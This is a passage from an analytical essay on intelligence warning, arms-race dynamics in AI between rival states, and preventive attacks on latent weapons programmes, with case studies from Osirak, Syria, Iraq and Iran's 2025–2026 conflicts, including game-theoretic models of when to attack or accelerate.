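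The rule is also easy to abuse, because anyone who wants an attack can name a larger loss. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the same attack would be worth making at any probability above 1 per cent. But an attack may start the war it was supposed to prevent. If it had a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of that size, its cost would rise from 50 to 250 and the threshold to 5 per cent. State A would still hold back at 3.1 per cent, but at 28 per cent the attack would now be worth making. State A should therefore ask people who don't favour an attack to estimate its costs, and check the assumption that it averts half the loss against what past attacks achieved.

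### A graded scheme

State A needs several levels of warning because measures differ so much in cost. In the scheme below, capability alone can trigger the first two levels, but a warning that names State B requires a specific sign.

| Level | What triggers it | What analysts issue | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning notice | AI capability anywhere, including in State A | A list of defences that may fail, naming no state | When tests show that the weakness has gone; analysts review it every year |
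| Search | A rival's model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, or its AI improves sharply | A list of specific signs to look for, with no claim about intent | After six months, unless the search finds something |
| Named warning | A specific sign that is much more common in states with a programme | A warning about one state, with a probability and the evidence for and against | On a fixed date, unless analysts have new evidence |
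| Urgent warning | Independent signs of an order, large-scale production or work on delivery | An estimate of the steps left and the time they would take | When the signs stop or analysts confirm an innocent explanation |

The planning notice keeps the sound part of the Los Alamos argument. Leaders learn early about a class of threats and can begin slow defensive work without anyone accusing a rival. It is a standing warning about State A's own weaknesses, and State A can end it by repairing them.

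For cyber weapons, the planning notice may be the only level that helps, so State A has to repair its software without waiting for a specific sign. The higher levels are more useful against a slower biological programme.

Davis wants the officials who must act on a warning to help choose and monitor its indicators, because they are then more likely to recognise their own reasoning when the warning comes. He admits that the officials may dominate the process, so analysts alone should decide whether an indicator has appeared. He also recommends listing both signs that a danger has grown and signs that it has fallen, which might have helped the KGB.

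Fixed expiry dates matter because an official takes a personal risk by letting a warning lapse but almost none by renewing it. Under this scheme, a warning expires unless someone produces evidence that was not in the last one. The right interval depends on the weapon. A warning about a cyber tool might need monthly review, since a single patch can make the tool useless, while one about a biological programme could run for a year.

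A search that finds nothing should lower the estimate only if it would probably have found something if a programme existed. In the earlier example, the specific sign appeared in 60 per cent of states with a programme, so its absence cut the estimate from 3.1 to 1.3 per cent. If State B hid its work so well that the sign appeared in only 10 per cent of such states, the estimate would fall only to about 3.0 per cent. State A could still end the search, because it can't keep every analyst on State B for ever, but the report should record that the search had little chance of finding a programme.

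On the known facts, State A should issue a planning notice covering software flaws and AI-assisted biology. It should also start a search, because State B's model has crossed a cyber threshold, but it has no grounds for a named warning. Suppose State B then moved its biology institute to the defence ministry. Analysts might judge that 30 per cent of states with a weapons programme would do this, compared with 10 per cent of states without one. That ratio of 3 would raise the estimated probability that State B has a programme from 3.1 to about 8.8 per cent. State A would have good reason to extend the search and look closely at the institute's equipment and suppliers, but it should not yet tell its leaders that State B is building a weapon.

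## Responding without feeding an arms race

State A's planning notice and search commit it to very little, but its leaders will probably want to do something more visible about State B's AI. State B will notice, and if its leaders already distrust State A, they may speed up their own AI work. State A's analysts will then see this as the evidence of hostility they were looking for.

### Two ways to get a rival wrong

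State A would then be caught in a security dilemma. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* argues that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and how easily observers can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. AI makes them hard to tell apart because the same models serve both purposes. Whether AI favours attack or defence is uncertain. A model that finds software flaws helps whichever side uses it faster, and some analysts fear that AI will favour attackers in biology.

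In a 1976 book, the political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposite ways in which states misjudge each other and end up at war. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, summarises them. In the spiral model, firmness causes war. A state threatens or punishes a rival, expecting it to behave better, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes that it was too mild and threatens more. In the deterrence model, firmness would prevent war, but the state makes concessions instead, expecting them to improve the rival's behaviour. The rival takes them for weakness, demands more, and ignores the final warning.

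Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, finds that states have gone to war both after overestimating a rival's hostility and after underestimating it. The historical record does not show which mistake is more common. Jervis writes that the appeasers of the 1930s completely misread Hitler, while their opponents failed to see that only a war would stop him. He also thinks we still cannot be sure that Britain read Germany's aims correctly before 1914.

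### Which rival State A faces

The handout's first test is whether the rival has large aims beyond those it declares, and whether it knows this about itself. A conscious aggressor will read concessions as weakness. A state that forgets its own aggression and sees itself as the victim may react to threats as a frightened state would. Another test is whether a concession would add to the rival's power. State A would increase State B's power by selling it advanced chips, but hardly at all by telling it about a software flaw both countries need to repair. The handout also includes a test of whether the rival's demands are legitimate, which doesn't help here because State B has not demanded anything.

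State A can't observe State B's aims directly, but it can compare the timing of the two countries' moves. A frightened State B should speed up or slow down after State A does, while an aggressive one would carry on regardless. The Soviet biological weapons programme expanded after President Nixon ended the American one, as the deterrence model predicts, although American deception about a secret programme makes this a weaker test.

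With AI, the timing of State B's speed-up is weaker evidence that State A provoked it, because companies in both countries speed up for commercial reasons. State A should look at what State B's government does, such as passing an emergency budget or taking over companies' computing power, and at whether its internal papers give State A's actions as the reason. The people who designed State A's response should not be the only ones to judge whether it provoked State B, because, according to the handout, states tend to underestimate how far their own behaviour provoked a rival.

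### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to warn him that a bomb might be possible. In 1942 James Conant, who helped direct the American research, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. By mid-1944 the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, employed about 125,000 people, and by the end of 1945 it had cost roughly $2 billion.

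By early 1942, the German army had concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war. German scientists continued reactor research on perhaps a thousandth of the American budget and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, since Germany had both the capability and a hostile government, but American leaders did less well at revising it. British intelligence had largely stopped believing in a German bomb by early 1944, yet the Manhattan Project continued at full speed even after the discovery in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb. As far as historians know, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left because the original reason for the project had gone. Soviet spies inside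 the project passed on the design of its plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test in 1949, so the race against Germany helped a different rival get the bomb.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket developed to carry a warhead between continents. American analysts then tried to estimate how many such missiles the Soviets would have.

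| US national estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to fire |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 at that date |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that date |
| **Actual number in September 1961** | **About 4** |

The 1958 figure was an estimate of how many missiles Soviet industry could build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, chose not to build that many, because the first missile was expensive and slow to fuel and he wanted to wait for a better one. He also boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, so an analyst who believed him would have been further from the truth than the 1958 estimate was. Analysts used satellite photographs to correct the estimate from 1960 onwards.

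John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. His administration soon learned that the United States was ahead, but it expanded the American force anyway and settled on 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. By October 1962 the United States had well over 100 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union a few dozen at most. By then Khrushchev had sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he was partly trying to offset the American lead. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, though nobody can say how many it would have built if the Americans had not built theirs first.

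### Chinese AI after DeepSeek

Some writers see the same habit in Western views of Chinese AI. In a June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Americans overrated China's language models and that fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate AI. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several benchmarks, only months after OpenAI introduced that model. Foreign analysts had also been wrong to dismiss China's plans to make its own chips.

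The American government's 2026 test of a later DeepSeek model slightly supports the sceptics, because anyone who trusted the company's own scores had overestimated the model. But the measured lag of eight months is much shorter than the several years some people had assumed.

Observers may also overestimate how much China wants to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not appear to be trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before the United States does. So far, the paper finds less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. It also notes that much of the lobbying for competitive policies comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the foreign threat. China could still feel compelled to race if it came to believe the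 United States was racing.

They add that this describes China's public behaviour, which matters because a secret programme would look the same from outside. On the evidence so far, an analyst can report that Chinese companies are close behind American ones, but not that China's government has decided to race.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the problem as a game between two countries. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that takes resources away from safety. In the game, exactly one country will develop AGI first.

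The winner receives a payoff of *A* and the other country a smaller payoff of *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below half, to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which stands for dangers such as new weapons, loss of control over the AI, and war.

If State B keeps to the baseline, State A gains by accelerating only when:

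(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win. If State B accelerates, State A loses *c* whatever it does, so it always gains by accelerating too. When the inequality holds, both states accelerate regardless of what they expect from each other, and each ends up worse off by *c* than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger than the left side, it is stable for both to keep to the baseline or for both to accelerate.

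Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. With a cost of 10, both countries accelerate. With a cost of 30, State A's payoffs are:

| | State B keeps to the baseline | State B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps to the baseline** | 60 | 14 |
| **State A accelerates** | 46 | 30 |

State A loses 14 by accelerating against a restrained rival and gains 16 by accelerating against a racing one. It should therefore accelerate once it puts the chance that State B is racing above 14 ÷ 30, or about 47 per cent. A warning that raised its estimate from 30 to 50 per cent would change its choice. If State B learned of this and accelerated in reply, each country would get 30 instead of 60, and the warning would have come true only because State A believed it.

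In a second version, the countries choose again in each round until one of them develops AGI. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is probably still some way off and the slower pace brings large benefits in the meantime. Threats of retaliation can deter a country from speeding up only if the other can detect the change.

Abraham and colleagues simplify by assuming that AGI will certainly arrive, that both countries agree about the risks, and that one country rushing does as much harm as both rushing. In practice, people disagree sharply about *c*. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to falling behind China recommended countering China's progress. In a second, bleaker RAND model, from Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the two countries sabotage each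 other in a single round, although adding shared catastrophic risks to the model could make cooperation possible.

### What each response does to a harmless rival

State A does not know which kind of rival it has, so it should ask what each response would do if the warning were wrong.

| Response | If State B is harmless | If State B is building a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligence collection | May show that the warning was wrong, but State B could mistake spying on its networks for preparations to attack | Finds specific signs sooner |
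| Patching and medical stockpiles | Still protect against criminals and natural epidemics | Weaken the kinds of attack that planners foresaw |
| Resilience | Still limits the damage from accidents and breakdowns | Leaves State B less to gain from an attack |
| Export controls on chips | Cost both countries trade, and give State B reason to distrust State A and make its own chips | Slow the training of new models more than the use of existing ones |
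| Speeding up State A's own AI | May start a race that neither country wanted | May keep State A ahead, but does not itself stop the weapon |

Patching software is the best response because it is worth the cost even if the estimated danger is low. If State A publishes its patches, they also protect State B, which probably uses much of the same software. Medical stockpiles need more care because State B could mistake them for preparations to attack, as a German spy might have mistaken the Allies' botulinum vaccine. State A can reduce this risk by announcing its stockpile, reserving it for civilians and favouring drugs that work against many diseases.

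In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose resilience on a larger scale. They want the United States to give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whether the technology comes quickly or slowly. They draw on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable because each superpower had missile submarines that could survive a first strike, and so had less reason to fire early for fear of losing everything. For AI, they propose making the companies, computers and supplies behind it harder to disrupt, and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled forces.

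The first half of this plan threatens nobody, but the second could alarm State B, which may not be able to tell a programme to defeat its AI weapons from a programme to defeat State B itself. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so fear of a disarming first strike could prompt an attack even if AI cannot make such a strike possible. Jackson (2026) adds in another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, that resilience can benefit even a country that does not win the AI sprint.

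Export controls are the hardest response to judge. If State B is an aggressor, State A should not supply it with advanced chips. If it is not, a broad ban hurts State B's drug companies, which are not making a weapon. Controls on equipment with few civilian uses would do less damage, but they would also do less to slow State B's AI. The United States has been inconsistent, first restricting chip sales to China and then allowing Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go there under certain conditions.

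State A should speed up its own AI only if it finds evidence that State B's government is racing. Speeding up without that evidence would add to the capability that State B's analysts may be treating as a warning.

### The case for staying ahead

Many people think this much restraint would leave a country behind. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Manhattan Project was an awkward model, because it was started for fear of a German bomb and the Germans were doing little to build one. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but describes what would make one safer. Such a project would need thresholds at which work stops, the freedom to stop racing if nobody could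 control the AI, and a division that tracks rivals' progress.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more carefully in June 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could later spend part of it on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the American terms. They add that it assumes the American government would choose to spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. The political scientist Graham Allison also believes the United States can compete and win.

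The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reopened the public argument on 12 September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Both men's companies are already ahead, so a shared slowdown might also suit them commercially. President Trump, who has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", dismissed the idea within two days, saying that a smart president was all AI needed to keep it in check.

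In RAND's terms, Trump seems to think that *A* is far larger than *B* and that *c* is fairly small. If he is right, the United States should accelerate no matter what China does, so a warning about China's progress should not affect the decision. A warning matters to leaders who think the risks justify restraint as long as the rival shows restraint too.

Aschenbrenner's argument can also support slowing down. If the eight-month estimate is roughly right, the United States has a lead and could spend a few months of it on safety without falling behind. But American leaders would have to keep checking for better Chinese models that haven't been made public, and a stolen American model could eliminate the lead immediately.

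## Preventive attacks on latent weapons capability, from Osirak to Iran

State A's leaders could also respond to a warning by bombing State B's laboratories. The earlier calculation assumed that such an attack would avert half the loss from State B's weapon. State A can check that assumption against past attacks on states that had some of the means to build a nuclear weapon but no bomb. These attacks were preventive, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. The governments that ordered them often called them pre-emptive, a word that properly applies only when the attacker believes its enemy is about to strike.

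### Osirak, 1981

In the mid-1970s Iraq bought a 40-megawatt research reactor, Osirak, from France. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to get a bomb, either by diverting its highly enriched fuel or by irradiating uranium in it and extracting the plutonium. Both would have been difficult, because France delivered the fuel in limited amounts, French technicians worked at the site and IAEA inspectors visited it. Iraq's Italian laboratory equipment could also separate only small quantities of plutonium. By Fuhrmann's definitions Iraq had partial latency at most, and the reactor had not yet started up.

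The evidence on intent was thinner. Iraq had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, but it had also fought Israel several times and never made peace. Better evidence came only after American forces captured Iraqi government records in 2003. From these, Hal Brands and David Palkki found in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) that Saddam Hussein had wanted a bomb so that Iraq could fight a long conventional war against Israel without fearing Israel's nuclear weapons. Israel's suspicion may therefore have been right, although nobody could have proved it in 1981.

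Iran, then at war with Iraq, bombed the Osirak site in September 1980 and did little damage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam would otherwise have had three to five bombs within four years at most. He called the raid "anticipatory self-defense at its best" and predicted that every future Israeli prime minister would do the same in similar circumstances.

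This policy became known as the Begin doctrine. Israel will not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction, and it does not wait for evidence that the enemy has decided to build them. In Singer's terms, Israel assumes that any state it regards as an enemy has maximum intent, and acts on capability.

The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously in Resolution 487 to condemn the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council also called on Israel to open its own nuclear plants to IAEA inspection.

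Historians still disagree about what the raid achieved. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, to argue that it strengthened Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Before the raid, some Iraqi scientists had explored routes to a weapon, but the programme lacked direction and firm political backing. Afterwards Saddam started a secret weapons programme, and the government released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it. The scientists switched from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which they could hide from inspectors. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that ten years after the raid Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability, even though the programme was seriously inefficient.

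Defenders of the raid reply that enrichment was a slower and more expensive route, and that without the resulting delay Iraq might have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, later thanked the commander of Israel's air force for making his job easier. Brands and Palkki's findings are also some evidence against the idea that the raid created Saddam's nuclear ambition.

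Both sides can accept that the raid made the technical work harder and the political commitment stronger. They disagree about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor under inspection, which nobody can observe. Braut-Hegghammer seems to have the better case on the years after 1981, because the secret programme stopped only when Iraq lost the 1991 war, which was fought over Kuwait. Western intelligence services had missed much of the programme, including one of its main enrichment methods.

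### Syria, 2007

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs of an almost finished reactor in the desert of eastern Syria, inside a building that looked ordinary from above. The reactor closely resembled the one that had produced plutonium for North Korea's bombs.

American analysts reported capability and intent separately. They had high confidence that the Syrian building held a reactor and that North Koreans had helped build it. The reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, so they thought Syria probably wanted plutonium for weapons. But they had only low confidence that a weapons programme existed, because they had found no plant to extract the plutonium and nobody working on a bomb.

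Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to destroy the reactor. Bush refused. He wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. He proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it, with force as a later option. Cheney, by then vice president, argued for an immediate strike, but he wrote in his memoirs that nobody else at the decisive meeting agreed.

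On 6 September 2007 Israel itself bombed the reactor. Olmert did not need the evidence that Bush had asked for, because under the Begin doctrine an enemy's secret reactor was enough to justify an attack. He also had less time, since bombing the reactor after it started up could spread radioactive material.

Syria did not retaliate. Israel kept silent for years, which let President Bashar al-Assad deny that he had lost anything important, and few other governments commented. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria is not known to have built another.

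Syria is the strongest case for a preventive attack, because its programme depended on one building above ground and on foreign help that it could not easily replace. Bush's standard of evidence was reasonable after Iraq, but it might have delayed a decision until the reactor was running. Nobody tried his diplomatic plan, which could also have worked.

### Iraq, 2003

The American case for invading Iraq rested heavily on the mistaken 2002 estimate. The Bush administration argued that waiting for certainty was too dangerous. The United States misjudged Iraq's capability as well as what Saddam was doing at the time. Iraq had neither the chemical and biological weapons nor the nuclear programme that the estimate described. Nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

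### Iran in 2025

By May 2025 Iran had enough uranium for nine or ten bombs if it enriched the material further. In March, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon. But they also thought that pressure on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to restart the old weapons programme had probably grown, and that a taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public was weakening, according to CBS News' *One U.S. report assessed Iran was 3 to 8 months from nuclear*.

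Israeli analysts saw much of the same data and concluded that Iran was rushing to build a nuclear bomb. According to Just Security, they thought Iran wanted one to make up for losing its regional allies, especially after Israel killed the leaders of the Lebanese militia Hezbollah in 2024. They also expected Iran to increase its stock of ballistic missiles from about 2,500 to 8,000 within two years. Israel's armed forces said that senior Iranian scientists were secretly developing every component of a nuclear weapon.

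Only the claim about components was direct evidence of weapons work, and outsiders could not check it. Iran's losses gave it a motive for building a bomb, but also a reason for caution, because it had fewer ways to retaliate if Israel caught it trying. The missile forecast partly explains the timing of the attack, because a strike would become more dangerous for Israel as Iran rebuilt its missiles, whether or not Iran was pursuing a bomb.

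American officials disagreed among themselves, as the CIA director's remark about a football team on the one-yard line showed. An intelligence summary written for the American military chiefs on 21 June, the day the United States attacked, estimated that Iran would need three to eight months to build a nuclear device if nothing went wrong, but found no sign that it had decided to build one. Few officials have argued for acting on capability alone as plainly as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. According to CBS News, when an interviewer asked him whether Khamenei had ordered a weapon, he called the question "irrelevant", saying Iran had everything it needed.

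Israel began its attack on 13 June, shortly before a planned sixth round of American talks with Iran. It bombed the enrichment plant at Natanz and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, as well as military commanders. Israel could not reach the most deeply buried sites without American help (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*). On 21 June the United States dropped its largest conventional bombs on the underground plant at Fordow and struck Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. All three sites were under IAEA inspection. Neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

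Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after giving a warning, at an American base in Qatar. The fighting lasted 12 days.

### How much the June strikes destroyed

Within two weeks, officials gave very different accounts of the damage. The White House used President Trump's claim as the title of a statement, *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025).

| Who made the estimate | Estimate |
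|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, within about a day | A setback of perhaps a few months, with low confidence |
| CIA director | Several key facilities destroyed, taking years to rebuild |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, 25 June | A setback of many years in Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
| IAEA director general, 29 June | Iran could resume enrichment within months |
| Pentagon, 2 July | A setback of one to two years |

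Some of these estimates are compatible because they concern different things. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* points out that Iran could take years to rebuild the three sites but would not need all of them to make a weapon. A small hidden plant might be enough if Iran still had enriched uranium and some centrifuges, the machines that enrich it.

An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment found that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact and that Iran had moved at least some of its uranium before the American attack (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025, *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear*). Vice President JD Vance argued that the uranium hardly mattered if Iran could no longer enrich it further or turn it into a weapon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a similar point about the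 destroyed plant at Isfahan, which converted uranium into metal, a necessary step in making a bomb. Whether they were right depends on what equipment Iran had hidden. Iran had been making centrifuges for four years without IAEA oversight, so nobody outside the country knew how many it had.

Political pressure made these estimates harder to trust, because analysts who thought the damage was light had some reason to keep quiet. The White House called the early assessment "flat-out wrong", and the FBI began investigating who had leaked it. In the month before the strikes, the director of national intelligence had dismissed two senior officials after their group contradicted the president on an unrelated subject.

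The strikes also reduced what outsiders could learn about Iran's programme. Before the strikes, inspectors could measure Iran's declared uranium, and the IAEA's guidelines call for them to verify highly enriched material every month. In early July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials said that enrichment had stopped because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but inspectors could not confirm this.

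On 27 February 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency told its member states that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended all enrichment, or say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran stored enriched material. Without access, the agency could not tell whether similar activity at Natanz and Fordow was repair work, removal of uranium or something else.

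### The war of 2026

The next day, 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) sets out the conflicting reasons American officials gave. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said Iran was building missiles and drones as a shield so that it could pursue a bomb. An unnamed official told reporters that Iran ultimately wanted nuclear weapons, but that its conventional missiles were the short-term threat.

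The association found no evidence that Iran had resumed enrichment or was trying to dig out its 60 per cent uranium. Work had continued at some sites the June strikes had not hit, including Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried complex near Natanz. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said on 2 March that his inspectors saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". Asked the next day whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb, he said no. His agency had lost access to the bombed sites, so his statements were weaker evidence than they would have been a year earlier, but the governments that had started the war published no stronger evidence.

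Diplomats had not exhausted the alternatives either. Iran and the United States had met in Geneva on 26 February, and Oman's foreign minister, who mediated, reported substantial progress. Iran had reportedly offered to pause enrichment for several years, accept broad verification and stockpile no enriched uranium. American officials thought Iran was not serious and objected to the size of the enrichment programme it wanted after the pause. Technical talks were due the following week.

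In early May, Reuters reported that two months of the new war had not changed American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, citing three people familiar with the assessments (full text in Arab News, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*, 2026). Before June 2025, American agencies thought Iran could probably enrich the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. After the June strikes, they estimated it would take nine months to a year.

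A short abstract of the Reuters report, listed under Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), gives a different figure, nine months, for the period before June 2025. In the full text, nine months is the low end of the estimate made after the strikes, so the abstract appears to give that figure for the wrong period.

On the Reuters figures, the June strikes added between three and nine months to the time Iran would need:

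Smallest increase: 9 − 6 = 3 months

Largest increase: 12 − 3 = 9 months

By May, the 2026 war had not measurably increased the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb, largely because American forces had concentrated on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry. Israel had hit some nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing plant in March. The June 2025 strikes had increased the estimate, but the gain was extra warning time rather than a delay to a bomb, because all the estimates count from a decision to build one and American intelligence had found no such decision.

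The true setback could be larger. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that Israel's killing of scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Rubio and others argued that Iran's damaged air defences would make it easier to attack again if Iran rushed for a weapon. But Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the programme, said Iran appeared to have kept all its enriched uranium. Much of it was probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The head of the American armed forces had told senators in June 2025 that his forces could not destroy the deepest storage at Isfahan.

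American aircraft struck Iran again in June, after a truce in April, according to RFE/RL's *Hours After Trump Warning, US Resumes Air Strikes On Iran*. A week later, American officials read out a draft agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026).

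Five months after that, inspectors still had no access to the bombed facilities. In its November report, described by the Saudi newspaper Okaz in *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*, the IAEA called the lack of information a serious proliferation concern. The agency did not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it held any nuclear material.

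American intelligence also had to judge whether more bombing would help. Gulf News' *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?* reports an assessment that further strikes would be unlikely to change Iran's negotiating demands much, and a low-confidence American estimate that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles after two campaigns intended partly to destroy them. UNN's *Trump named the Iranian nuclear facility that the United States will strike* reports that Trump said in late November that Iran had not restored its bombed nuclear facilities and that he had seen no serious activity at Pickaxe Mountain. He said he would bomb the site anyway if the fighting resumed.

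So far, Iran does not appear to have followed Iraq's course after Osirak. This is only modestly reassuring, because Iraq's secret programme went largely undetected for a decade and inspectors cannot enter the relevant sites in Iran.

In November 2026 Trump also said there were signs that Iran was looking at chemical and biological weapons because the United States had kept it from getting nuclear ones. NDTV Profit's *Is Iran Developing Biological Weapons?* reports that American officials were divided over related Israeli intelligence, and that some recalled the errors over Iraq. Iran denied the claims and also compared them to those made about Iraq. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether Trump was right or the United States was again inferring weapons from a motive. If he was right, the attacks had pushed Iran from a programme that inspectors could once measure to others that leave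 far fewer traces.

### When states attack

These cases are too few to show a pattern. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities, and tested what distinguished those pairs of countries from others. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking countries that they had fought before, that were highly autocratic, or whose foreign policy interests were very different from their own.

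All three factors concern the relationship between the countries or the target's type of government, rather than its equipment. Governments have apparently never treated nuclear capability alone as sufficient grounds for attack. Japan and the Netherlands have that capability, and nobody has bombed them for it. Governments attack capability when it belongs to a state they already fear. The Begin doctrine is therefore less unusual than it sounds, but leaders who call an adversary's intent irrelevant have usually already decided that it is hostile.

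In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Debs and Monteiro explain why states sometimes attack without good evidence. In their model, one state can invest in a weapon that would greatly increase its power, and a stronger rival can attack to stop it. If the rival can see the investment, there is no war, because the threat of attack deters the weaker state from starting. War becomes possible when the weaker state might build the weapon in secret and reveal it only when it is too late to attack.

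The earlier rule for when a measure is worth taking gives a simplified version. If an attack harms State A by an amount *C* whether or not State B has a secret programme, and prevents a loss of *L* if State B has one, State A gains by attacking when the probability of a programme is above *C* ÷ *L*.

If State A never attacked on ambiguous evidence, State B would build the weapon. If State A always attacked, State B would gain nothing by building it, so State A would gain nothing by attacking. In the only stable outcome, State B builds often enough to keep the probability at exactly *C* ÷ *L*, and State A attacks some of the time.

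Let *L* be 100. If an attack costs 40, the probability of a programme is 40 per cent, so 60 per cent of State A's attacks hit a country without one. If better weapons cut the cost to 10, the probability falls to 10 per cent and 90 per cent of attacks hit a country without a programme. Debs and Monteiro also find in the full model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is that the target has no programme. A low cost of attack deters most secret programmes, but it also makes the stronger state more willing to act on weak evidence.

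The model is applied to Iraq in 2003, when the United States expected an easy victory, had ambiguous evidence and attacked a country with no weapons programme. The model assumes that leaders correctly estimate the losses and expense of a war, and in 2003 they plainly did not. It is more persuasive about the value of information. Inspections make an attack less likely because they deter secret work and reassure the rival when there is none. In Iran, the June strikes ended inspections at the most important sites, and the second war began eight months later.

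### The Caroline test and latent capability

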